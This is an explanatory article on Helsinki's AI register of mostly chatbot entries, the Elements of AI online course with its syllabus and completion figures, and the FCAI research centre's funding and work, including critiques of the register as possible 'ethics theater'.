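# Helsinki's public AI register and Finland's AI education hub

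## What is the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, and how did Helsinki become an AI hub?

Helsinki, Finland's capital, is home to three artificial intelligence (AI) initiatives that people often cite together, although different bodies run them. The City of Helsinki keeps an AI register, a public list describing the AI and algorithmic systems it uses. The University of Helsinki and a private company run Elements of AI, a free online course. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a research partnership between two universities and a state-owned research institute. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets up a public database similar to the city's register, but for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on welfare or hiring.

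In 2017 Finland was among the first countries to launch a national AI programme. Its objective, according to FCAI's *The Finnish AI Ecosystem*, was to make Finland a leader in the application of AI. That focus suits a country of fewer than six million people, which was unlikely to outspend the United States or China on building the largest systems. In March 2019 the programme's steering group published a progress report with recommendations, business case studies and the views of a panel of AI professionals. Applying AI widely requires people who understand it and firms willing to try it, and FCAI set out to train such people and work with such firms.

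### Who founded FCAI and how it works

Aalto University and the University of Helsinki already shared a computing research institute, the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), when they launched the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). The launch was probably in 2017, since FCAI held its third annual "AI Day" in November 2019. In June 2018, FCAI announced that VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland was joining as the third founding member, bringing industry contacts and experience in applied technology. The hub belongs more to the capital region than to Helsinki proper, since Aalto's main campus is at Otaniemi, in the neighbouring city of Espoo.

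Samuel Kaski, a professor of machine learning at Aalto, directs the centre. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Research Council of Finland, the state's research funder, says in its profile *FCAI* that the centre's research concentrates on three issues: data efficiency (learning from few examples), understandability, and trust and ethics.

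HIIT's *FCAI Community is open to researchers interested in developing or applying AI* describes FCAI as both a research organisation with its own agenda and an open community of researchers, companies and public organisations, an unusual combination for a research centre. Any researcher at Aalto, the University of Helsinki or VTT could apply to join. A member might be a computer scientist working on FCAI's core methods or a chemist who wanted to use them, and in either case their home institution paid their salary. This openness makes it easy to spread methods across fields, but it also makes FCAI's work hard to separate from ordinary university research, which complicates any reading of its budget and results.

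FCAI's education programme ranges from doctoral training to Elements of AI, its best-known part outside Finland. FCAI signed an agreement with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, centred on the institute's work on engineering with data. It also hosts the Helsinki unit of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning groups that later became the basis for a much larger plan.

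### Where the money comes from

FCAI owes much of its standing to being a flagship, a research centre with long-term funding from the Research Council of Finland, which was called the Academy of Finland in English when FCAI started. The council's flagship programme favours clusters that combine strong science with business cooperation and effects on society. The University of Helsinki's *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland* puts the first grant at €8.3 million for four years from January 2019, with a possible four-year extension. FCAI received the extension, which runs to the end of 2026. It reported that the council had reserved up to a little over €11 million for this second term, with half confirmed at once and half due in early 2025.

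The two flagship grants total at most about €19 million. FCAI's total budget is usually given as €250 million over eight years, so the grants cover roughly 8% of it. According to the University of Helsinki, the rest of a flagship's budget comes from the EU, companies and the participating organisations.

The €250 million looks like a planned budget rather than a record of spending, because FCAI gave that figure before the first term began and was still giving it when the second was confirmed. The other 92% is not private money. Finnish universities get most of their funding from the state, and a good part of what they count as their contribution is probably the pay of researchers they would have employed anyway. The new money from FCAI's flagship status is the €19 million, an ordinary sum for the scheme. The Research Council of Finland put the whole programme at close to €300 million for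 14 flagships, or about €21 million each.

### Inference from simulators

FCAI's *ELLIS Institute Finland* names probabilistic machine learning, simulator-based inference and user modelling as the core of its research. Scientists use simulator-based inference to study processes they understand well enough to simulate on a computer but not well enough to solve on paper.

Take an epidemiologist with a program that imitates the spread of a bacterium through a day-care centre. Feed in an infection rate and the program produces an invented outbreak. The epidemiologist has the opposite need, though: there is a real outbreak on record, and the rate behind it is unknown. The textbook tool is Bayes' rule,

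p(rate | data) ∝ p(data | rate) × p(rate).

In words, the plausibility of a rate after seeing the data is proportional to its plausibility beforehand, multiplied by the probability that this rate would produce exactly these data. That probability is called the likelihood. The program contains thousands of chance events, such as who played with whom and who recovered on which day, so the same recorded outbreak could have come about in an astronomical number of ways. Running the program is easy, but computing the likelihood is infeasible because it means adding up the probabilities of all these ways.

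The simplest approach is to guess a rate from the plausible range, run the simulator, and compare the simulated outbreak with the real one on a few summary figures, such as the share of children infected. The method keeps rates that produce a close match and discards the rest. After enough rounds, the spread of the kept rates shows the likely answer and how uncertain it is.

This method wastes most of its runs. Suppose a run takes one minute and one run in a thousand comes close enough. Collecting 100 acceptable rates would then take 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. More efficient methods also use the runs that fail. A machine learning model estimates from all the runs so far how the mismatch between simulated and real data depends on the rate. It then proposes a rate where it predicts a good match or where its prediction is still uncertain. If that reduced the number of runs to 300, the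 job would take five hours. The time saved matters more with slower simulators, and some scientific simulators take hours or days for a single run.

None of this makes up for a bad simulator. If the program leaves out something that matters, such as children catching the infection at home, the method will produce an estimate that looks precise but is misleading. The summary figures can also be a problem. When two quite different rates give the same share of infected children, running the simulator more times won't show which rate is right.

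### Virtual laboratories and the people in them

In its second term, FCAI put more weight on "virtual laboratories", which apply the same idea to research and development. Chemists looking for a new drug repeatedly design a molecule, make it, test it and analyse the result. Making and testing take most of the time and money. In a virtual laboratory, a simulator does part of that work, and a machine learning system selects candidates for real experiments. FCAI (2023) credits the approach to a 2022 paper by Arto Klami and colleagues.

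User modelling is useful here because the chemist's goal is hard to write down. A useful drug has to be potent, safe and possible to manufacture, and an experienced chemist weighs these against one another partly by intuition. A system that optimises a fixed score may therefore propose molecules that score very well but that no chemist would pursue. A system can instead treat the chemist's judgements as data. It offers candidates, records which one the chemist prefers, updates its estimate of what the chemist wants, and uses that to choose the next candidates.

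This is hard because chemists change their minds as they learn, and they may start choosing strategically to steer the system once they notice that it responds to their choices. A good user model has to account for the user's own plans, whereas a film recommender can mostly rely on past ratings. For drug development, FCAI says that virtual laboratories "could help" medicinal chemists to optimise chemical reactions. Kaski's line of research has since won funding from outside Finland. Tech.eu's *Finland's new AI powerhouse* (2025) reported that the European Research Council had awarded Kaski a €2.5 million Advanced Grant, the only one to go to Finland in that round.

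### Results, ethics and outside judgement

FCAI reported 2,550 peer-reviewed publications for 2019 to 2022. International teams wrote 65% of them, and 11% had co-authors from industry. FCAI classed 22% of the publications as highly cited. If that has its usual meaning, the most-cited 10% of papers in a field worldwide, FCAI's share is a little over twice the average. Over the same years, FCAI also reported more than 100 doctorates and 800 master's degrees, and work with more than 100 companies.

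These are good numbers for a small country, but they cover a community that any researcher at three large institutions could join, and many of the papers would have appeared without FCAI. The industry share is perhaps more informative, because VTT joined to bring researchers and firms together, and the flagship programme pays for that work.

Ethics is a formal part of FCAI's research agenda, and some of the work is written for the public. Jaana Leikas, a researcher at VTT, listed ten things that people and society should watch out for as AI develops, along with ways to cope. FCAI has also reported on two language technology projects, LAREINA and ALT-EDIC, which develop speech models for special purposes and for languages with fewer speakers. This is a practical question of fairness for Finns, because their language offers developers a far smaller market than English does. FCAI publishes totals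 for papers, degrees and companies, but these don't measure social effect. FCAI also does not supervise public bodies. The city is responsible for its own AI register, which it built with the Finnish company Saidot.

Outside judgement of FCAI has come mainly through funding decisions, which can involve demanding reviews. When the Research Council reviewed four other flagships at their halfway point, an international panel read the original applications, reports on the past two years, stakeholder surveys and new plans, and then interviewed the people in charge. At its own halfway decision, FCAI received a grant up to a third larger than its previous one.

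### ELLIS Institute Finland and the end of the flagship term

FCAI's eight-year flagship funding ends at the end of 2026. Preparations for what follows began in December 2024, when ELLIS Institute Finland was founded as an expansion of the ELLIS unit that FCAI hosts. It is the second institute in the ELLIS network, after one that opened in Tübingen, Germany, in 2023. According to Aalto University's *Finland is strongly investing in AI and establishing an ELLIS institute*, Aalto coordinates the institute, and all 13 Finnish universities are equal partners. VTT has also joined.

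The Ministry of Education and Culture is giving ELLIS Institute Finland €40 million, about twice what FCAI received in total from the flagship programme. A foundation set up by Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish company Silo AI, is providing a further €10 million for up to 15 professorships, according to the German AI research cluster Cyber Valley. FCAI mostly linked people who already had posts in Finland, whereas the institute recruits new ones, competing with technology companies that pay far more than universities. By December 2025 it had recruited ten principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, and moved into premises at Otaniemi beside a training centre for users of the LUMI supercomputer, according to FCAI (2025). It is not due to be fully operational until 2032. In August 2026 ELLIS Institute Finland (2026) advertised a programme for researchers within three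 years of their doctorate who want to turn their work into a company. The first group is expected in early 2027.

Whether FCAI would have a successor depended on an open competition. The Research Council of Finland let flagships that were ending apply alongside newcomers and designed the review to give both an equal chance. It received 36 applications (Research Council of Finland, *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call*, 2026) and set aside €60 million for the first four years. In November 2026 it chose six flagships (Research Council of Finland, *Suomen Akatemia valitsi kuusi uutta lippulaivaa*, 2026), including one for AI expertise.

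That flagship is called FCAI-X. Aalto coordinates it, and its task is to develop new AI methods, according to Aalto University's *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (2026). The €60 million averages €10 million per winner, but the awards vary. University of Turku's *Turun yliopistoon merkittävä lippulaivarahoitus Suomen Akatemialta* reports more than €11 million for a flagship on the welfare state and more than €7.8 million for one on emotions, both running from January 2027 to April 2031. Turku was not among FCAI's founders but is a partner in FCAI-X.

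## What does Elements of AI teach, and whom has it reached?

Elements of AI is meant for people who have never programmed or studied advanced mathematics. It opened in May 2018, and its founders wanted to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finland's population, about 55,000 people. Ville Valtonen of Reaktor, a technology consultancy in Helsinki, devised the concept. Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, became the lead instructor. Reaktor also contributed service designers, content designers and an art director, according to the credits published by Elements of AI.

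Employers helped spread the course early on. The university and Reaktor invited companies to join an "AI Challenge" by training their staff, and about 320 had signed up by mid-2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Finland globalises AI training programme*. Nokia and the telecoms operator Elisa committed to training all their employees. In June 2022 Reaktor's education team left to form a separate company, MinnaLearn (2022), which now runs the course with the university.

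### The syllabus

Elements of AI has six chapters of three sections each, according to its *Course overview*. Chapter 1 covers the definition of AI, related fields and the philosophy of AI. Chapter 2 presents problem solving as search. A program identifies the possible situations and the moves between them, then looks for a route to the goal. In a game, it must also allow for the opponent's replies.

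Chapter 3 is about probability, and chapter 4 introduces machine learning through two simple methods. A nearest neighbour classifier labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. Regression predicts a number, such as the price of a flat, by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Chapter 5 covers neural networks, which connect many simple units that each compute a similar weighted sum. Chapter 6 discusses predictions about the future and the effects of AI on society.

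The probability chapter is probably the most demanding for a beginner. It teaches Bayes' rule, the same rule that FCAI's researchers apply to simulators, but in a form that needs only multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *The Bayes Rule*, a set of course notes posted online, includes an example about breast cancer screening with made-up percentages. Suppose that 5 in 100 women have breast cancer, and that the test finds 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

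The prior odds are 5:95. A positive result is eight times as likely with cancer as without it (80% versus 10%), so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 40:95, so the probability of cancer is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Counting women gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, while 95 of the 950 healthy women also test positive. Most positive results therefore come from healthy women, even though the test detects 80% of cancers.

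The next section of the chapter applies the method to many pieces of evidence at once. A spam filter can start with the odds that any message is spam and multiply them by one likelihood ratio for each word. This is called "naive" Bayes classification because it treats the words as independent when they aren't. Similarly, a second positive mammogram would raise the odds to 320:95, or 77%, only if the two tests' errors were independent. Something in the woman's tissue that caused one false alarm may well cause another.

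### Exercises, grading and credits

Fredrik Heintz, who ran the Swedish version at Linköping University, described the teaching method in a paper with Roos, *Elements of AI* (2021). The course has no video because they considered text easier to skim and reread. It has 25 exercises, and software marks the multiple-choice ones. At least three other learners grade each written answer from 1 to 5, and a teacher then decides whether it passes. Each learner must grade at least three answers to every written question, which makes marking practical on this scale and exposes learners to other ways of answering.

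In 2021, learners had to complete all the exercises and get at least half right to earn a certificate. They now have to complete only 90%, still with at least half right, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, an entry on the EU's digital skills platform updated in July 2026. The pass mark is lenient, but Aschemann estimates the work at 30 to 60 hours, which is a serious commitment for someone with a job.

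People who finish the course can then claim two free university credits by enrolling at the University of Helsinki's Open University. Linköping University added a six-question test, with one question per chapter and a pass mark of four, which students took while logged in under their own names. Nearly 3,000 people had earned Swedish credits this way by spring 2021. The test is better evidence of what a person knows than the ordinary certificate, which doesn't establish who did the exercises.

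### From 1% of Finns to two million sign-ups

By mid-2019 the course had 140,000 students from 80 countries. Computer Weekly reported that it had reached its Finnish target within four months, and that its makers now hoped to train 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people.

In December 2019, during Finland's presidency of the Council of the EU, the Finnish government offered the course free to every member state. Timo Harakka, then employment minister, recalls on the Elements of AI home page that the course replaced "the usual pens and notebooks and trinkets" that a presidency gives out. The European Commission translated the course into the EU's official languages. Universities and other local partners then launched the national versions, beginning with Latvia in May 2020, and Finnish embassies helped promote them.

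The course passed one million learners in May 2023. The University of Helsinki reported in *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* that women made up 40% of participants and people over 45 more than a quarter. According to the course's home page, the share of women is more than double the average for computer science courses. More than two million people had registered by July 2026, so the second million took about three years, compared with five for the first. The national versions have been unevenly maintained. Aschemann notes that nobody actively maintains the Austrian one, and that the provider sends Austrians to the German-language version while it looks for a new partner.

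### How many people finished?

All these totals count enrolments. The best completion figures date from May 2021. That month, the Finnish government and the university reviewed the EU roll-out in a statement that FCAI republished, and Heintz and Roos gave figures for Sweden and the world. The numbers of finishers below are calculated from the published rates.

| May 2021 | Enrolments | Completion rate | People who finished | Source |
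|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 244,902 | 15.9% | about 39,000 | FCAI |
| Sweden | 33,184 | 19.4% | about 6,400 | Heintz and Roos |
| World | about 680,000 | 11.9% | about 81,000 | Heintz and Roos |

These are good completion rates for a free online course. Heintz and Roos cite an average of 3.1% in 2017 and 2018 across edX, a large American course platform. People who stop after chapter 3 may also have learned something useful, and anyone can read the material without registering.

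The course fell far short of its EU target, though, which was to train 1% of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. According to FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, enrolments had reached 0.055% of the population, about one-eighteenth of the target. The 39,000 people who had finished the course came to less than a hundredth of it. The pandemic had delayed many launches, and some countries had joined only the month before. But even if all two million people registered by 2026 lived in the EU, they would make up less than 0.5% of its population.

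In the same announcement, Sari Lindblom, the university's rector, said that about 2% of Finns had completed the course. That would be some 110,000 people, well above the 81,000 who had completed it worldwide. *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, a later release from Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, says instead that more than 2% had "attended". The rector's figure was almost certainly a count of enrolments.

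The published totals also limit how many Finns could have completed the course. If the EU count includes Finland, at most 39,000 Finns had finished. If it excludes Finland, subtracting the 39,000 EU finishers from the world total leaves at most 42,000 for Finland and all non-EU countries combined. Either way, fewer than 0.8% of Finns had completed the course after three years. The founders met their original 1% target within months if everyone who signed up counts as taught, but if only people who finished count, they had not met it by May 2021.

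The same caution applies to the current total of two million registrations. At the 2021 worldwide completion rate, about 240,000 people would have finished, which is still a lot for one introductory AI course. The rate may have changed since then.

### What do learners gain?

No published study appears to have tested learners' knowledge or attitudes both before and after Elements of AI. Heintz and Roos evaluated satisfaction and workload among the Swedish students who sought credits. The average score in 2020 was 4.4 out of 5, and 74% thought the time needed matched the credits. Those students had chosen to register with a university as well as take the online course, so they were probably keener than most. Their validation test measured what they knew at the end, but some may have known the material before they started.

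Evaluations of similar courses have weaknesses too. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), a paper on a University of Texas course for a broad audience, reports that participants' ratings of their own skills rose on all ten questions about AI literacy. But participants gave both the "before" and "after" ratings at the end of the course, when they had reason to think that weeks of study had taught them something. The survey also counted towards their grade.

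The makers of Elements of AI could run a much stronger test by inviting new registrants to join a trial, giving a random half access at once and the other half two months later, and testing everyone just before the second group starts. People who finish the course may be more able to begin with, so the comparison should include everyone in both groups, even those who dropped out. Hundreds of thousands of people sign up each year, so finding enough volunteers should not be hard.

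### Generative AI and the later courses

The outline of the syllabus has changed little since 2018. In May 2025 its six chapters covered the same topics that Computer Weekly described in 2019. None of the 18 section titles mentioned generative AI or language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The makers may have revised the text within sections. In 2023 Roos acknowledged that text generation had become commonplace since the course was planned, and said that people needed to approach AI critically.

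Bayes' rule and regression haven't gone out of date, and a learner who understands false alarms can better judge many claims about AI. The gap is still serious, because the course is meant to explain the AI in people's everyday lives, and for many people that now means a chatbot. Some teachers fill the gap themselves. Bird's *CS123, Intro to AI*, a set of notes for an American college course, uses exercises based on chapter 3 and adds separate weeks on generative AI, prompt writing and building a chatbot.

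The University of Helsinki has added courses related to Elements of AI. Building AI, also made with Reaktor, shows how the algorithms work. According to Misheva's *Building AI*, the course takes about 50 hours and has three difficulty levels, with tasks ranging from multiple choice to Python programming. The University of Helsinki's *Open online courses or MOOCs* lists Ethics of AI, worth two credits, and a newer series on AI in society, with short courses on democracy, discrimination and justice. It is unclear how much the City of Helsinki contributed to the ethics course.

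### Selling AI literacy to companies

MinnaLearn also sells training to employers. Its *Elements of AI for Business* keeps four of the original six chapters and drops the ones on problem solving and probability, including the material on Bayes' rule. A newer product, Get AI Ready, takes less than an hour and can include the employer's own AI policies. In its listing at the education trade show Bett, MinnaLearn reports that about 80% of users were more interested in using AI at work afterwards. That result may please employers who want staff to adopt AI, but it doesn't show whether staff can spot a wrong answer.

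The EU AI Act has given MinnaLearn a sales argument. Article 4 of the Act has applied since February 2025 to organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work. Its original wording, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required them to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In March 2026, the Elements of AI page for Ireland still advertised that the Act made training mandatory for all staff using tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Valtonen (2025) went further in *What Companies Need to Know About AI Literacy* and wrote that firms must show that people had taken the training and "reached the required understanding".

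The law has since moved away from that reading. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 requires organisations only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Valtonen's article still quoted the old wording in October 2026.

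The duty is still binding, however. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as an "obligation of means", which requires an employer to make an effort but not to achieve a set result. National authorities began enforcing it in August 2026 and can impose penalties, according to the European Commission guidance quoted by 9am.works (2026).

Employers have a good deal of freedom in how they comply. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the Act requires neither standardised training nor certificates, though it recommends keeping records and points employers to free courses. A firm could therefore use the free version of Elements of AI for general background, but would have to add training on the AI systems its staff use and the risks those systems pose. The regulator's suggested basic content includes large language models, so most firms would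 need to cover those as well.

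## What does Helsinki's AI register tell the public, and what does it leave out?

Elements of AI explains how AI works in general, while Helsinki's AI register lists AI systems the city itself uses. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as a window to "all of the artificial intelligence systems" that the city currently uses. That is a strong claim, given that the register had only nine entries in September 2026, eight of them chatbots.

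### The launch with Amsterdam

Helsinki and Amsterdam announced their registers together on 28 September 2020, at the Next Generation Internet Summit. The Finnish company Saidot built both. Teivainen reports in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world's first open AI registers* that Helsinki's mayor, Jan Vapaavuori, said AI could give people better services anytime and anywhere. Amsterdam's deputy mayor, Touria Meliani, spoke of helping the public understand algorithms.

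*Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) quotes a more practical reason from Pasi Rautio, who led Helsinki's work on data and AI. Rautio said that the city expected to use more AI and could do so widely only if people trusted it. The register was partly a way to earn that trust in advance.

Helsinki's register began with five entries. Four were chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking, and the fifth was a system for managing the city library's collection. Amsterdam's began with three, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020): automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates the probability of an illegal holiday rental. The rental algorithm can help the city decide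 whom to investigate, and none of Helsinki's five systems had that kind of power over residents.

Both cities said they would add more systems within months, but city departments did not have to list anything. Meeri Haataja, Saidot's chief executive, told The Batch for *Transparency for Smart Cities* that departments were taking part voluntarily, to build and keep citizens' trust. Helsinki also chose a broad definition of AI. A spokesperson said the city would include simple programs that the public might think of as AI even if experts did not.

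### What an entry should contain

The cities also published a white paper, *Public AI Registers*, to encourage other governments to follow them. Amsterdam Smart City's *Amsterdam and Helsinki first cities in the world* names its authors as Linda van de Fliert, Rautio and Haataja. They proposed that a register should disclose eight matters about every system:

- its purpose and impacts
- who is accountable for it
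- the datasets behind it
- how it processes data
- what the organisation does about discrimination
- how people oversee it
- its risks and the measures against them
- its explainability, or how far someone can account for its results

The record was meant to cover a system's whole life, including its shutdown, and to serve individual citizens, independent auditors and public debate. A plain description and a phone number may be enough for a resident, but an auditor will want error rates and test results.

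### One entry in detail: the chatbot Into

The chatbot Into belongs to International House Helsinki, an advice service for newcomers. It answers questions from people who have moved to the Helsinki region from abroad or are thinking of doing so. The City of Helsinki's *International House Helsinki Chatbot Into* begins with an overview and contact details, including an email address and a phone number. The responsible unit is the economic development department of the City Executive Office, and the supplier is IBM.

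The section on datasets covers the training questions, which city experts supplied as samples of what customers ask. IBM's Watson Assistant builds a model from them. When someone types a question, the model predicts its topic, and Into replies with an answer that staff have written in advance. Into is therefore a rule-based chatbot, which can't invent an answer but can give the wrong one. For example, a newcomer who asks about a tax card might get an accurate reply about opening hours.

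The city also tests the model with some of the sample questions. This shows how well Into handles questions phrased by city experts, but a newcomer writing in a second language may phrase them quite differently.

The development team helps correct for this by reading logs of each question and answer from real conversations to find topics that need more sample questions or better replies. The city deletes the logs after 30 days, but it is unclear from the entry whether the 30 days start with the conversation or with the team's analysis of it. The city keeps statistics on use and response rates for longer.

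Under non-discrimination, the city acknowledges that Into works only in English and doesn't automatically correct spelling mistakes, which may make it harder for non-native speakers to use. This is the most useful admission in the entry, because many of Into's intended users are not native English speakers.

Human oversight takes place mostly before and after a conversation. Staff write the answers and later review feedback, logs and a list of topics that Into could not handle. A user can also switch to a human adviser. The risk section covers only the danger that people will type in personal data the service doesn't need. An automatic filter deletes social security numbers and email addresses from the logs, and staff are supposed to catch any other personal data, presumably including names and phone numbers.

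The entry covers seven of the white paper's eight matters at least in part. Explainability has no heading, although the description of the model partly addresses it. The omissions within the other seven are more important. The city says it measures the share of correct answers but gives no figure. The risk section does not mention wrong answers, although bad advice about an official procedure could waste a newcomer's time or money.

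A resident can learn from the register who runs the chatbot Into, that IBM hosts it in Frankfurt and whom to call about it. The entry doesn't show how often Into is wrong, or whether misspelled questions fail more often than others. It offers no complaints procedure beyond contact details and feedback channels. These gaps are tolerable because Into makes no decisions about anyone, so there is nothing to appeal. They would be serious in an entry for a system that ranked job applicants or picked out families for investigation.

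The City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* states that the city uses urban data and AI only with residents' permission, but the register's entry for Into doesn't describe any point at which users give that permission.

### Nine entries after six years

The register grew from eight entries in December 2023 (Wray, 2023, *Helsinki commits to explainable AI and human oversight*) to nine in September 2026. The table is based on the descriptions in the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*.

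| Entry | Subject | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Urho | Outdoor activities and sports facilities | Rule-based; no longer in use |
| Summer job voucher chatbot | Applying for and using the voucher | Trained on customer service data |
| Parking chatbot | Parking in the city | Recognises the topic, then follows rule-based paths and draws on open data |
| Into | Services for people moving from abroad | Rule-based |
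| Hester | Health and social services | Rule-based, with a transfer to live chat |
| Obotti | Book recommendations at Oodi, the central library | Works out a reader's interests from text or speech |
| Talbotti | Invoices and financial services | Learns from customer service data |
| Rental apartment search chatbot | Finding a rental home | Rule-based |
| Intelligent Material Management System (IMMS) | The library collection | Tracks tagged items and moves them under rules that staff adjust |

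The library system differs from the chatbots and probably does more on its own than any of them. It helps distribute about 1.8 million items among the city's libraries, which influences what readers find on the shelf, and it handles no personal data. The city describes five of the eight chatbots as rule-based, and none of the overviews mentions a large language model.

Some of the register's text is out of date. The entry for Urho opens with a notice that the service has closed, but a later sentence describes the chatbot as still in use on the city's sports websites. The entry includes no date or reason for the closure. The library system is listed as "still in the deployment phase" seven years after the city introduced it in May 2019. These errors are small, but the city promises constant updates, and a list this short should be easy to keep correct.

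The register also keeps little history. City of Helsinki (2021) listed separate chatbots for maternity clinics and health centres, but neither has its own entry now. Hester covers both subjects and has probably replaced them, though readers have to infer this. The white paper had proposed that entries follow a system until it was no longer used.

The city does not appear to have published how many people visit the register or how much feedback they send through it. The nearest figure is for use of the services themselves. The city's annual report, *Vuosikertomus 2025*, puts chat and chatbot conversations in health and social services in the tens of thousands for the year, without separating those handled by people from those handled by software.

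### AI outside the register

Helsinki's ambitions for AI go well beyond chatbots. In August 2025 the city council adopted a strategy for the years to 2029. It commits the city to using AI's potential in developing services and processes, and calls Helsinki a pioneer in the ethical use of AI, according to an excerpt in *Miten Helsinki hyödyntää tekoälyä suunnittelussa ja rakentamisessa* (Lehmuskoski, 2026). These slides, from April 2026, are by Ville Lehmuskoski, head of the Urban Environment Division, which plans and maintains the city's streets, parks and buildings. They place the division at levels 1 to 2 on a five-level scale of AI adoption and describe several trials.

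In one trial, software looks for buildings in aerial photographs. Buildings under 30 square metres have not needed a permit since the start of 2026, so they no longer reach the city's map through the permit process, but they still count towards how much an owner may build on a plot. Another trial compared the city's property register with aerial photographs and found most of the errors. A third sorted residents' messages about street and park maintenance, much like the reporting tool that Amsterdam put in its register on the first day. The division recommended connecting the Helsinki tool to the existing feedback system.

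It also plans to use AI to check land leases, including rent collection and contract compliance, and to develop an advice service for builders in 2026 and 2027. In April 2026 the city invited suppliers to discuss a camera system that reads number plates. The City of Helsinki's *Kutsu markkinavuoropuheluun* (2026) states that the invitation is not a call for tenders, so the cameras were only an idea at that stage.

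This does not prove that the register omits anything it should contain. A list of systems in use need not include trials and plans, although the distinction is not always clear. The parking chatbot is on the register, and its entry describes it as partly a way to try out new technology. A better test will be whether the register lists these tools if the division adopts them permanently. Software that finds unregistered buildings or checks tenants' contracts would affect residents more directly than anything now on the list.

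The annual report raises similar difficulties. In 2025 the City Executive Office identified and developed uses for automated decision-making, but such decisions can follow fixed rules without AI, and the report doesn't identify a system in operation. Residents also made 173,269 symptom assessments that year in Omaolo, an online health service that has no entry in the register and that the report doesn't describe as AI. Whether it should have an entry depends on how it works and how broadly the city chooses to apply its already broad definition of AI.

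The clearest mismatch concerns AI use by the city's own staff. City of Helsinki (2026) states in its principles for communications that the city uses AI to draft, summarise and structure texts, yet no entry in the register covers this. If the register is meant to show all the AI systems the city uses, leaving this out is an omission. But the register's heading refers to AI used "as part of our city services", and an earlier plan, City of Helsinki's *Ethical principles and the algorithm register*, referred to algorithms in the city's digital services. On that narrower reading, the register need not include a writing aid for office staff. The city could clear up the confusion by choosing one of the two descriptions.

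### The eight ethical principles

Helsinki put a set of ethical principles for data and AI up for public discussion at City Hall in December 2022, and Wray reported on the result a year later. The City of Helsinki lists eight principles: people-orientedness, transparency, explainability, fairness and equality, responsibility, privacy, security and human control.

Two of them bear directly on the register. The one on responsibility requires each service that uses AI to have a responsible party whom customers can contact, and the entry for Into meets that standard. The one on transparency commits the city to sharing all relevant information unless the law forbids it, disclosing known shortcomings in its data and publishing source code when possible. The entry for Into lists some shortcomings but omits an accuracy figure that the city already collects, which is hard to reconcile with sharing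 "all the relevant information".

Mikko Niemi, a data scientist for the city, told Wray in 2023 that explainability required special measures only when an algorithm was complicated and the risks were fairly high, and that the city had probably not had such a case yet. This is consistent with the register, which lists many rule-based chatbots. Niemi added that the city had a contract element for AI systems but was still working out how to monitor compliance with the principles.

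### A public utility or "ethics theater"?

Less than a month after the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, welcomed the registers for presenting AI as ordinary technology, a utility that a city manages alongside its others. He thought mundane entries about parking and library books helped counter fears of killer robots. Floridi also argued that a register could improve a city's behaviour even if nobody read it, because officials who know that "someone may be watching" will think harder about what they deploy.

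Floridi thought trust required accountability as well as openness. He argued that feedback "should have some real teeth" and that residents should help design services before the city introduces them. At the time, the two cities' lists had eight entries in total, and he expected the registers to grow.

In *Dutch Comfort*, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen (2021) argued that a voluntary register will fill up with harmless systems, while the ones that hurt people, in welfare and policing, stay off it. Both had done fieldwork on technology and government in the Netherlands, and they had in mind a recent Dutch case. The government fell in 2021 after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud. They argued that a register that omits such systems can make a government look open without making it answerable, which they called "ethics theater".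 They also objected that systems are registered only after a city has decided to use them, so the register skips the question of whether the city should use AI for the task.

They called the entries in both registers "largely uncontentious". This describes Helsinki's list, which was harmless in 2020 and still is, better than Amsterdam's. In Amsterdam, the city they knew best, one of the three entries helped the city look for illegal landlords. Amsterdam had also listed a trial that monitored the distance between people in crowds during the pandemic, but removed it from the register's homepage in 2021.

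The absence of welfare and policing systems from Helsinki's register doesn't mean that the city is hiding them. In Finland the police belong to the state, so their software would not appear in a city's register. The state also runs Kela, the agency that handles most social security benefits. Kela (2026) published its own AI register in February, covering chatbots that give pre-written answers, the processing of attachments to benefit claims and a language model that analyses customer feedback. By 2035 the agency wants to use AI as much as possible, including in decisions on benefits. Its register is therefore probably more relevant than Helsinki's to concerns about a Finnish version of the Dutch scandal.

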